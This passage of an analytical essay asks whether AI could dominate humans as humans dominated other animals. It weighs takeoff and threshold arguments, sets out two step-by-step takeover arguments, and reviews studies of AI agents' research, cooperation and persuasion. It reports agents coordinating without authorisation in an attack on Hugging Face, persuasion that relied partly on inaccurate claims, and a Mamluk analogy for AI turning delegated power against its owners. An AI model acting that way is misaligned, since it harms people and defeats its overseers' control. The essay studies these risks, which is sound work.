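Yudkowsky's next example was AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that the company DeepMind had described only weeks earlier, in October 2017. Human players learn from a vast stock of recorded games and from stronger players, and even a very talented person who had to work out the strategy alone would lose to a professional. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and played against itself. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

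AlphaGo Zero refutes the general claim that no single system can surpass what a civilisation has learned about a subject. It is weaker evidence about subjects other than Go. The program played about 4.9 million games in those three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. It could do so because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and the rules determine who has won. Nobody can simulate the long-term effects of badly prepared manioc in the same way. Yudkowsky asks why knowledge in general should be different, given that civilisation also had no teacher. One reason is that people had to try most things in the physical world. A machine that thought much faster would still have to wait for the results of many experiments.

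Yudkowsky also cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, the world's best player, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum, guided by four chess masters. He concludes that human brains combine inefficiently, presumably because speech carries so little information between them. That is a fair point about making one difficult decision together. But Kasparov had learned from trainers, books and earlier champions, so the game matched one very good product of chess culture against many weaker ones, rather than an individual against accumulated culture. Chess also forces a team to work on one move at a time, whereas shipbuilders can work on different parts of a ship at once.

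Yudkowsky's remarks about slow speech answer Chollet better than either game does. Nobody can copy knowledge from one brain to another, so every child has to learn from scratch. If civilisation is powerful because people share what they know, machines that shared knowledge faster and more accurately could be more powerful still. This reply relies on human power coming from a network of minds, so its conclusion is no longer about one superior mind. Faster communication would not remove every obstacle, since the laser builders Collins studied often failed even after talking to people with working lasers.

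Chollet also argued that children who grow up without human company never develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky compares this with sight. The part of the brain that handles vision does not develop properly without light in childhood, yet it contains much inherited machinery for seeing. Since children have always grown up among other people, human brains could evolve to rely on that company. We therefore cannot infer from an untaught person's helplessness how much of a normal adult's ability comes from culture, which weakens Carlsmith's example too.

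Another of Yudkowsky's comparisons supports Chollet's argument more than his own. Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in 1517, who could not tell that it would cool a house because nobody then knew how pressure affects the temperature of a gas. He uses the story to show how a far more capable mind could find solutions that people would not recognise in advance. But people in 2017 had the same kind of brains as people in 1517, and could understand the design because of five centuries of accumulated physics and engineering.

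### A Stone Age genius and an ordinary American

Grace makes the objection with two imaginary people. Alice, a Stone Age genius, might struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America, can get drinks from across the ocean, furniture, electronics and information. Grace says that intelligence probably produced much of Bob's power, but that it was the intelligence of Alice and everyone who came between them.

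She infers that an AI system only as clever as a person could do almost nothing by itself. A system twice as clever as anyone else could only acquire a larger share of existing technology. It would not have technology twice as good as everyone else's, because one individual adds so little to the total.

Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, which needed about 100,000 people and several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with the extraordinarily intelligent mathematician John von Neumann working on it. She concludes that we should not expect an entity somewhat cleverer than a person to invent better weapons than an organisation of that size.

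Most of those 100,000 people built and ran the plants that made uranium and plutonium, so thinking was only part of the work. A much faster thinker might have designed the bomb sooner but would still have needed the plants. Grace's conclusion is harder to apply to an AI system that is far cleverer than people, or to one running as 100,000 copies. She allows for the second case when she says that only a society-sized entity is likely to have society-sized achievements.

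Grace thinks an AI system's power would also depend on what people let it do. Bob's power varies enormously with whether anyone employs him, listens to him or elects him president. AI systems might have no legal rights and earn no wages, in which case the money from their work would go to their owners. She sees no more reason for such a system to build up a private stock of technology than for a household to do so instead of selling its labour. The household comparison works for a small system, but a million copies working together would be more like a country, and countries do keep technology to themselves.

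However, Grace's best guess is that AI systems would easily outdo people at extracting information from humanity's stockpile and at coordinating. If so, explaining human success by culture rather than individual intelligence may make little difference to the conclusion about AI. AI systems could be in an even stronger position than the explanation based on individual intelligence suggests.

AI still depends on people having recorded the knowledge it extracts. A commenter in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* suggests that someone in 1950 who had the code and computing power for a modern language model might not have got it to do much, because there was no internet for it to learn from.

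### Steps that can happen only once

Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that people differ from chimpanzees in two ways that AI cannot repeat. People have a symbolic language in which they can express and develop complex ideas, and they have technology that improves over generations. Chimpanzees have neither. Later minds can improve the language and the technology, but they cannot repeat the step from having neither to having both, because people have already taken it.

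Vinding infers that people would not find advanced AI as baffling as chimpanzees find human politics. People already understand a good deal of physics, computation, economics and game theory, which would also apply to AI.

He also questions the idea that all human abilities fall within a tiny range far below what is possible. Chess players have ratings that predict how they will score against one another. An early beginner is rated about 300, the highest rating a person has reached is 2882, and Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would be rated about 3600. On that scale, the best person is much closer to perfection than to a beginner. Computers took more than four decades to progress from beating novices to beating the world champion in 1997.

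The chess figures do not make the remaining gap safe. The standard formula for a player's expected score is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Here d is the opponent's rating minus the player's. With a gap of about 700 points, E is 0.017, so the best human would score less than 2 per cent against a perfect player. In a contest for power, losing almost every time matters more than being close to the limit of what is possible. Understanding the opponent would not help much either, since the losing chess player fully understands the rules.

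Dominance also doesn't always require an ability that the other side lacks entirely. The Aztecs, like the Spaniards, had language and technology that improved over generations, and they still lost their empire to Cortés and his native allies. Vinding's argument is more convincing about the size of the gap. It gives good reason to doubt that the gap between AI and people would be as large as the one between people and chimpanzees, but a smaller gap might be enough for AI to dominate.

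There could also be other first steps. People have never been able to copy a trained mind in minutes or merge what two minds have learned, and either ability might change how knowledge accumulates as much as language did. Vinding's argument does not rule this out, because it concerns only two steps that people have already taken.

### Would AI repeat the human jump?

People who study AI risk use "takeoff" to mean the period when AI goes from roughly human abilities to far greater ones. Some expect it to be sudden, partly because of Bostrom's argument that small changes in the brain led to an enormous gain in human power.

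Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues for a more gradual change. He reasons that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build slightly worse AI first, and that AI will already transform the world. He expects world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At recent growth rates of about 3 per cent a year, output doubles in about 23 years; doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 per cent a year. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that even this gradual takeoff would be much faster than any mainstream view predicts.

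Christiano explains the human jump by pointing out that evolution did not select chimpanzees for inventing things. Their lack of technology therefore does not show that a mind slightly less capable than a human one would be useless for invention. AI companies try to make every version of their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to rise more steadily.

Ngo developed this explanation in a written debate with Yudkowsky in 2021. He attributes the gap between people and chimpanzees to larger brains, small changes in motivation and attention that make people better at learning from others, and the rich culture in which children grow up. Once copying was accurate enough for culture to accumulate, human abilities rose quickly. AI developers train their systems on human language and writing from the beginning, so access to culture cannot suddenly give a later system a large advantage over an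 earlier one.

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* makes a related argument about how learning is organised. Evolution makes a small change to the genes in each generation, and each individual then learns for a lifetime and dies. Almost all of that learning was lost until culture began to accumulate, when progress suddenly became much faster. AI training does not throw away a lifetime of learning before each small improvement, so it has no such waste to eliminate.

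Yudkowsky thinks this takes the wrong lesson from human history. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's mechanisms but less than 10 per cent of the human effect on the environment. Brains that evolved for making handaxes and outwitting rivals could later design nuclear power stations without further biological change. Like Bostrom, he concludes that a small change in the design of AI could have equally large effects. He expects AI to have thresholds too, though they may differ from those in human history. For example, people cannot join brains together to make a larger one, whereas developers can often give an AI system more computing power.

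A chain reaction illustrates what Yudkowsky means by a threshold. If 1,000 neutrons each produce 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, and after 10,000 rounds there will probably be none left. If each produces 1.001, there will be about 22 million after as many rounds. He thinks AI that improves AI could behave similarly. But the illustration does not show how close AI is to a threshold, or whether shortages of chips, electricity or experimental results would slow the process.

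Carl Shulman, a researcher who took part in the same debate, suggested that AI could gain suddenly from making fewer mistakes. As with errors in copying a technique, the effect grows with the number of steps. If a project has 500 steps and all of them have to be right, raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent per step raises the chance of success from less than 1 per cent to about 61 per cent. Shulman thought such gains could matter in engineering, management, strategy and persuasion, and that AI systems might develop a "super-culture" that people could not. The calculation exaggerates the effect for most large projects, where people check one another's work and can correct a mistake before it ruins the result.

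Ngo and Christiano have the better explanation of the human past. Humans did not become powerful as soon as their brains grew, as Chapman's point about the dates also suggests, and inherited know-how explains the delay. Their argument is good evidence that AI will not jump in power for the reason humans did, but weaker evidence that it will not jump at all. Yudkowsky's case for other thresholds is hard to assess because he has declined to describe the changes he has in mind, saying that a correct description could help people build dangerous AI.

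Training inside human culture removes one possible source of a late jump, but it also speeds up AI development by letting AI systems skip most of the hundreds of thousands of years that people spent accumulating know-how. Ngo's argument is about how suddenly one AI system might surpass another, not whether AI systems will eventually surpass people.

### AI as a tool and AI as a rival

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, drew a more reassuring conclusion from human history in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They argue that the important thing is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that people have always used technology to increase theirs. Modern people differ little biologically from people who lived before modern technology, but are so much more powerful that they could count as "superintelligent" by comparison. They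 see AI as another such technology, which can also make people more powerful. They doubt that AI will outperform people at many real-world tasks by as much as it does at chess.

Grace had made a similar point about comparing AI with people who use AI. An AI system that made art by itself would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist using the AI tools of late 2022.

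The essay's history agrees well with the archaeological evidence, but earlier tools had no goals of their own, so people could safely count every new spear as an addition to human power. They can count an AI system the same way only if it does what they want. Narayanan and Kapoor would limit the power that people give to AI systems, and they expect companies to have good business reasons to keep control. They therefore disagree with Yudkowsky less about how humans became dominant than about whether people would set such limits and be able to enforce them.

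Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, took the opposite view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe intelligence as predicting the world and steering it towards chosen outcomes, and they call it humanity's special power because people can apply it to so many problems. They emphasise how much faster than brains machines could be, and calculate that a computer could run human-quality thought about 10,000 times as fast as a person even if it needed 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one signal from a neuron.

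At that speed, a year's thinking would take less than an hour. This is a substantial reply to the claim that human power took a long time to build up, at least for the part of the work that is thinking. It applies less well to the parts that depend on slow experiments, construction or other people's consent.

AI systems that learn from human culture might also take on human values, which would make conflict less likely. Grace thinks this is possible because image systems learn what faces look like without leaving out the nose, and systems trained on human examples might learn human values almost as well. *Human Values Are Contingent*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives a reason to doubt this. People may feel empathy partly because evolution produced a shortcut: a brain can use itself to imagine what another, very similar brain is going through. An AI system does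 not start with a humanlike brain, so it cannot use the same shortcut, and it might learn to predict pain in others without being moved by it. On this view, a system could learn human know-how without the sympathy that often keeps people from using it against one another.

### Two repaired arguments

The original human–animal argument moves from the intelligence of individuals to the power of a species. One way to repair it is to keep the idea of a single superior mind but compare that mind with human society instead of with one person:

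1. Humans dominate other animals through know-how and cooperation that other animals cannot match.
2. People may build a single AI system that can obtain the know-how it needs from them or work it out for itself.
3. That system may be so capable that it could gain more power than organised people could, even if they had other AI systems to help them.
4. It may act on its own, in pursuit of goals that conflict with human ones.
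5. Therefore a single AI system could come to dominate humans.

The argument now depends mostly on premise 3, and the comparison with animals gives that premise little support. No individual human ever gained power over other species by outdoing a whole society. AlphaGo Zero outdid a whole society at Go, but gaining power over people would also take materials, machines and time for experiments. An AI system would have to get these without much human help, or keep people helping until it no longer needed them.

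The other repair replaces the single mind with a population:

1. Humans dominate other animals because large numbers of people share know-how, improve it and act together.
2. People may build many AI systems that can do these things better than people can.
3. People may give those systems enough access to money, machines and one another to use what they know.
4. The systems may pursue goals that conflict with human ones, and work with one another more than with people.
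5. Therefore AI systems could together come to dominate humans.

This version fits the human past much better, and it does not require any one system to be cleverer than the cleverest person. Ord's millions of cooperating copies and Carlsmith's company without people are both examples. But premise 4 must then be true of a whole population of systems. If the systems had different goals, or worked for rival owners, people might play some of them off against others, as Cortés did with the peoples of Mexico. People might equally end up like the Tlaxcalans, who chose the winning side and became its subjects.

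## Whether AI systems can obtain what culture gave humans

To gain power as humans did, AI systems would need knowledge, a way to add to it, partners, influence over people, and money or machines to act with. By late 2026 they had a great deal of written knowledge and were very good at persuading people by text, but they were much weaker at open-ended research and owned nothing.

### Learning from the written record

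Developers make a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, by training a program to predict text. The program assigns a probability to every possible next word in a passage. The training software then slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next word more probable. A common measure of the error is −ln p, where p is the probability the program gave to that word. If p rises from 1 to 50 per cent, the error falls from about 4.6 to 0.7.

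A language model that predicts recipes well must have stored, in some form, the fact that bakers let dough rise before baking it. After training on trillions of words, far more than any person could read, it can answer questions about manioc, gunpowder and tax law without having been taught each subject separately. But much of what people know was never written down, as the builders of TEA lasers discovered, and a model has to get that knowledge from other sources, such as video or practice.

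Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that such models are more like writing, print and libraries than like intelligent agents. They also compare the models with markets, where a price sums up what many buyers and sellers know about a product while leaving out most of the detail. A model sums up human writing in a similar way. In their account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. *AI as Social Technology*, a later paper that builds on this work, calls it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

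This is a good account of where a model's knowledge comes from, but a less convincing reason not to worry about agents, because developers can put a model inside a program that lets it run software, read the results and decide what to do next. By 2026, such agents could work for days with little human help. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle investigate the world as people do, but in 2025 they thought all existing systems were very far from doing so. They also point out that imitation would be pointless without innovation.

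### Adding to what people know

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could make discoveries in AI. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, rented computers for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the two original papers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

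The two AI-written papers scored two and one out of six, both clear rejections. The agents had managed all the engineering, including fixing faulty computer set-ups and running hundreds of experiments, but their judgement was much worse. They started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

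Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, had already argued that AI is a normal technology, so they were not neutral. But the team published the graders' reviews, and when it repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that model failed in much the same ways. Companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

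AI companies report faster progress, though outsiders cannot easily check their figures. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May. In September it estimated, using its own models, that Claude, under human supervision, was leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page document on the model's abilities and risks does not mention this.

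The companies' figures are compatible with the independent test, because an agent can write most of a laboratory's code without being able to tell a promising research question from a poor one. Kirgis's team also cites experiments in which agents beat human experts at AI research tasks that a computer could score. Such tasks, like Go, give an agent quick feedback on how well it has done, which is rare in open-ended research.

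Groups of AI agents can build on one another's work, at least in simulations. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes agents that set up institutions and extended objects left by earlier agents. They did so only when their environment was stable enough and they had suitable limits and motives. Otherwise, their societies collapsed or stopped developing. A simulated world is much simpler than the real one, so this is only weak evidence that agents could accumulate useful technology by themselves.

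### Copying a model and teaching a child

A child may need twenty years to learn what an engineer knows, but an AI company can train a model once and then copy its weights exactly. In Henrich's terms, the copying loss α falls to zero. The model's skills also cannot be lost the way human skills are when the last expert dies without an apprentice.

However, exact copying preserves only what is already in the weights. What an agent learns on a job usually stays in the record of that job, and its successor may get only a short summary. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured what such summaries lose, using 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. In one version, one agent played eight lives and kept its whole history. In another, eight agents played one life each and left the next agent a note of at most 300 characters.

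All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight agents, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four lives. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries. Nothing was lost when each new agent received the complete record of earlier lives. When only the writer of each note could read that record, the chain recovered 70 to 82 per cent of the loss in the games where the loss was largest. An agent that could not yet explain an odd event left it out of the note, so its successors never got the evidence they needed to work out the rule. The length limit was not the main problem, because the designers had fitted the rules of every game into 300 characters.

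People did better in a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues. Players in chains of eight passed on messages about unfamiliar video games, and the chains improved about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. The games were different, so the comparison is loose. In *Language and Experience* (2025), simulated learners generally improved over ten generations, but they sometimes got worse because a message about one strategy steered later players away from another. Agents could avoid some of these losses by passing on their complete records, which human teachers cannot do.

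A model can also learn things from others that it could not invent itself, as the chimpanzees in Zambia did with the peanut machine. *GlossoGen* (2026) reports that only sufficiently strong models could develop a new language together, but weaker models could learn some of these languages from the stronger ones.

Exact copying removes the differences between learners, which are a source of new ideas. Suppose 100 researchers work independently on a problem and each has a 2 per cent chance of solving it. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 87 per cent. If 100 copies of a model all reason in the same way, the chance stays at 2 per cent. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because developers can give them different instructions and add randomness to their answers.

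Competition can quickly remove such differences. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up groups of 20 agents that used the same model but had slightly different instructions. The agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. Whenever one went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with an agent that had a reworded copy of a successful agent's instructions.

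In a market that charged agents for the length of their output, all the final agents descended from a single founder in eight of ten runs. Accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. The market did not reward wrong answers, but the agents that wrote less survived, and they also made more mistakes. A market that fined agents for mistakes raised accuracy to 94 per cent and kept about five founding lines on average. Chance explains part of the loss of founding lines, since only about seven survived when the researchers replaced agents at random.

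Farrell and colleagues worry that relying on models could make human culture more uniform, because models tend to be most accurate about situations that are common in their training data and least accurate about rare or new ones.

### Cooperation among AI systems

AI systems can develop shared conventions without a leader. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired agents at random and had each choose a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last five turns and was not told it belonged to a group. Groups of 24 still settled on a single letter, and with three of the four models they did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

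The groups often favoured a particular letter even when agents tested alone had no preference, so tests of one agent may not predict how a group will behave. Agents that always chose a different letter could sometimes change the whole group's choice. With one model, 2 per cent of the group was enough, while another required as much as 67 per cent.

Critics objected that such results are indistinguishable from data leakage, meaning the models may have learned about similar experiments from their training text. The researchers responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025).

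Agreeing on a letter requires no sacrifice, but cooperation is harder when each agent can do better by leaving the sacrifices to others. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied this problem in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, using models that are now out of date. An agent could give some of its resources to a partner, which received twice the amount given. The richer half of each group of 12 survived into the next generation, and newcomers saw the survivors' strategies.

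Over ten generations, only the groups using Claude 3.5 Sonnet became clearly more cooperative, and only in three of five runs. In those three runs, first-generation agents gave away an average of at least 50 per cent of their resources, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. This small difference at the start may have determined whether cooperation grew.

Newer models do not always cooperate more. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. When the models played once, they consistently betrayed one another. Cooperation increased most when players could sign contracts that rewarded it, or hand the decision to a mediator whose plan they knew in advance. Playing many rounds helped much less when partners kept changing.

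Other tests found large differences between models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's models cooperated 69 to 72 per cent of the time and Google's between 8 and 57 per cent. *The Memory Curse* (2026) found that memory of earlier rounds also affected how often some models cooperated. In one game, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time when it could see one earlier round, but only 25 per cent when it could see 80. Gemma-3-12B always cooperated, however many rounds it could see.

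These games are a poor guide to agents that share a goal, because they have much less to gain by betraying one another. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that hundreds of OpenAI agents had coordinated without authorisation in an attack on the company Hugging Face. AI systems can evidently work together in large numbers, but the experiments give little reason to expect them to side with one another regardless of their goals.

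### Persuading people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

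| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI system and studied what it would have said in their earlier conversations, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

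AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from writing more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Groups of persuaders that made more claims changed people's minds more, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones.

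AI seems to have persuaded people mostly by drawing quickly on a large stock of information, not by understanding each person unusually well. Studies disagree about how much tailoring messages to the listener helps, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026).

In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years.

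Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the policy discussions, AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

The experiments also put the human persuaders at some disadvantage. They could not paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply, and they were talking to strangers by text. They might have done better face to face, or with people who already trusted them. Changing an opinion or giving away a few pence is also a much smaller commitment than joining a war, as Cortés's allies did. An AI system could hold many such conversations at once, but only if it had access to the accounts and platforms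 needed to reach people.

### Property, rights and physical means

Societies give people legal rights as well as knowledge. An adult can usually own property, open a bank account, sign contracts and sue anyone who breaks them. People also have bodies that can build, carry and fight. An AI system generally has none of these rights and no body of its own. The computers it runs on belong to someone who can switch it off, and, as Grace points out, the money it earns may go to its owner.

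This lack of standing also limits cooperation among AI systems. The contracts in Tewolde's experiments worked because the rules of the game enforced them. Outside a game, AI systems would need a court or some other way to enforce contracts, and human courts do not hear cases that AI systems bring on their own behalf.

Owners can delegate much of what AI systems lack without any change in the law. Kirgis's agents had a budget, rented computers and an email account, although none of it legally belonged to them. A company could also let an AI system trade shares, hire contractors or run a factory. Governments could go further and grant AI systems rights of their own, as they allow companies to own property and go to court.

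People can take back what they have delegated, but only if they notice a problem in time and still have the power to act. Medieval sultans of Egypt bought enslaved boys, known as Mamluks, and trained and armed them as soldiers. In 1250 a group of Mamluks killed the sultan, and Mamluks went on to rule Egypt for more than 250 years. They already had the weapons and could use them without the sultan's help. AI systems in 2026 still needed people to supply electricity, replace chips and repair data centres, so any that turned against their owners would have needed other people to keep them running.
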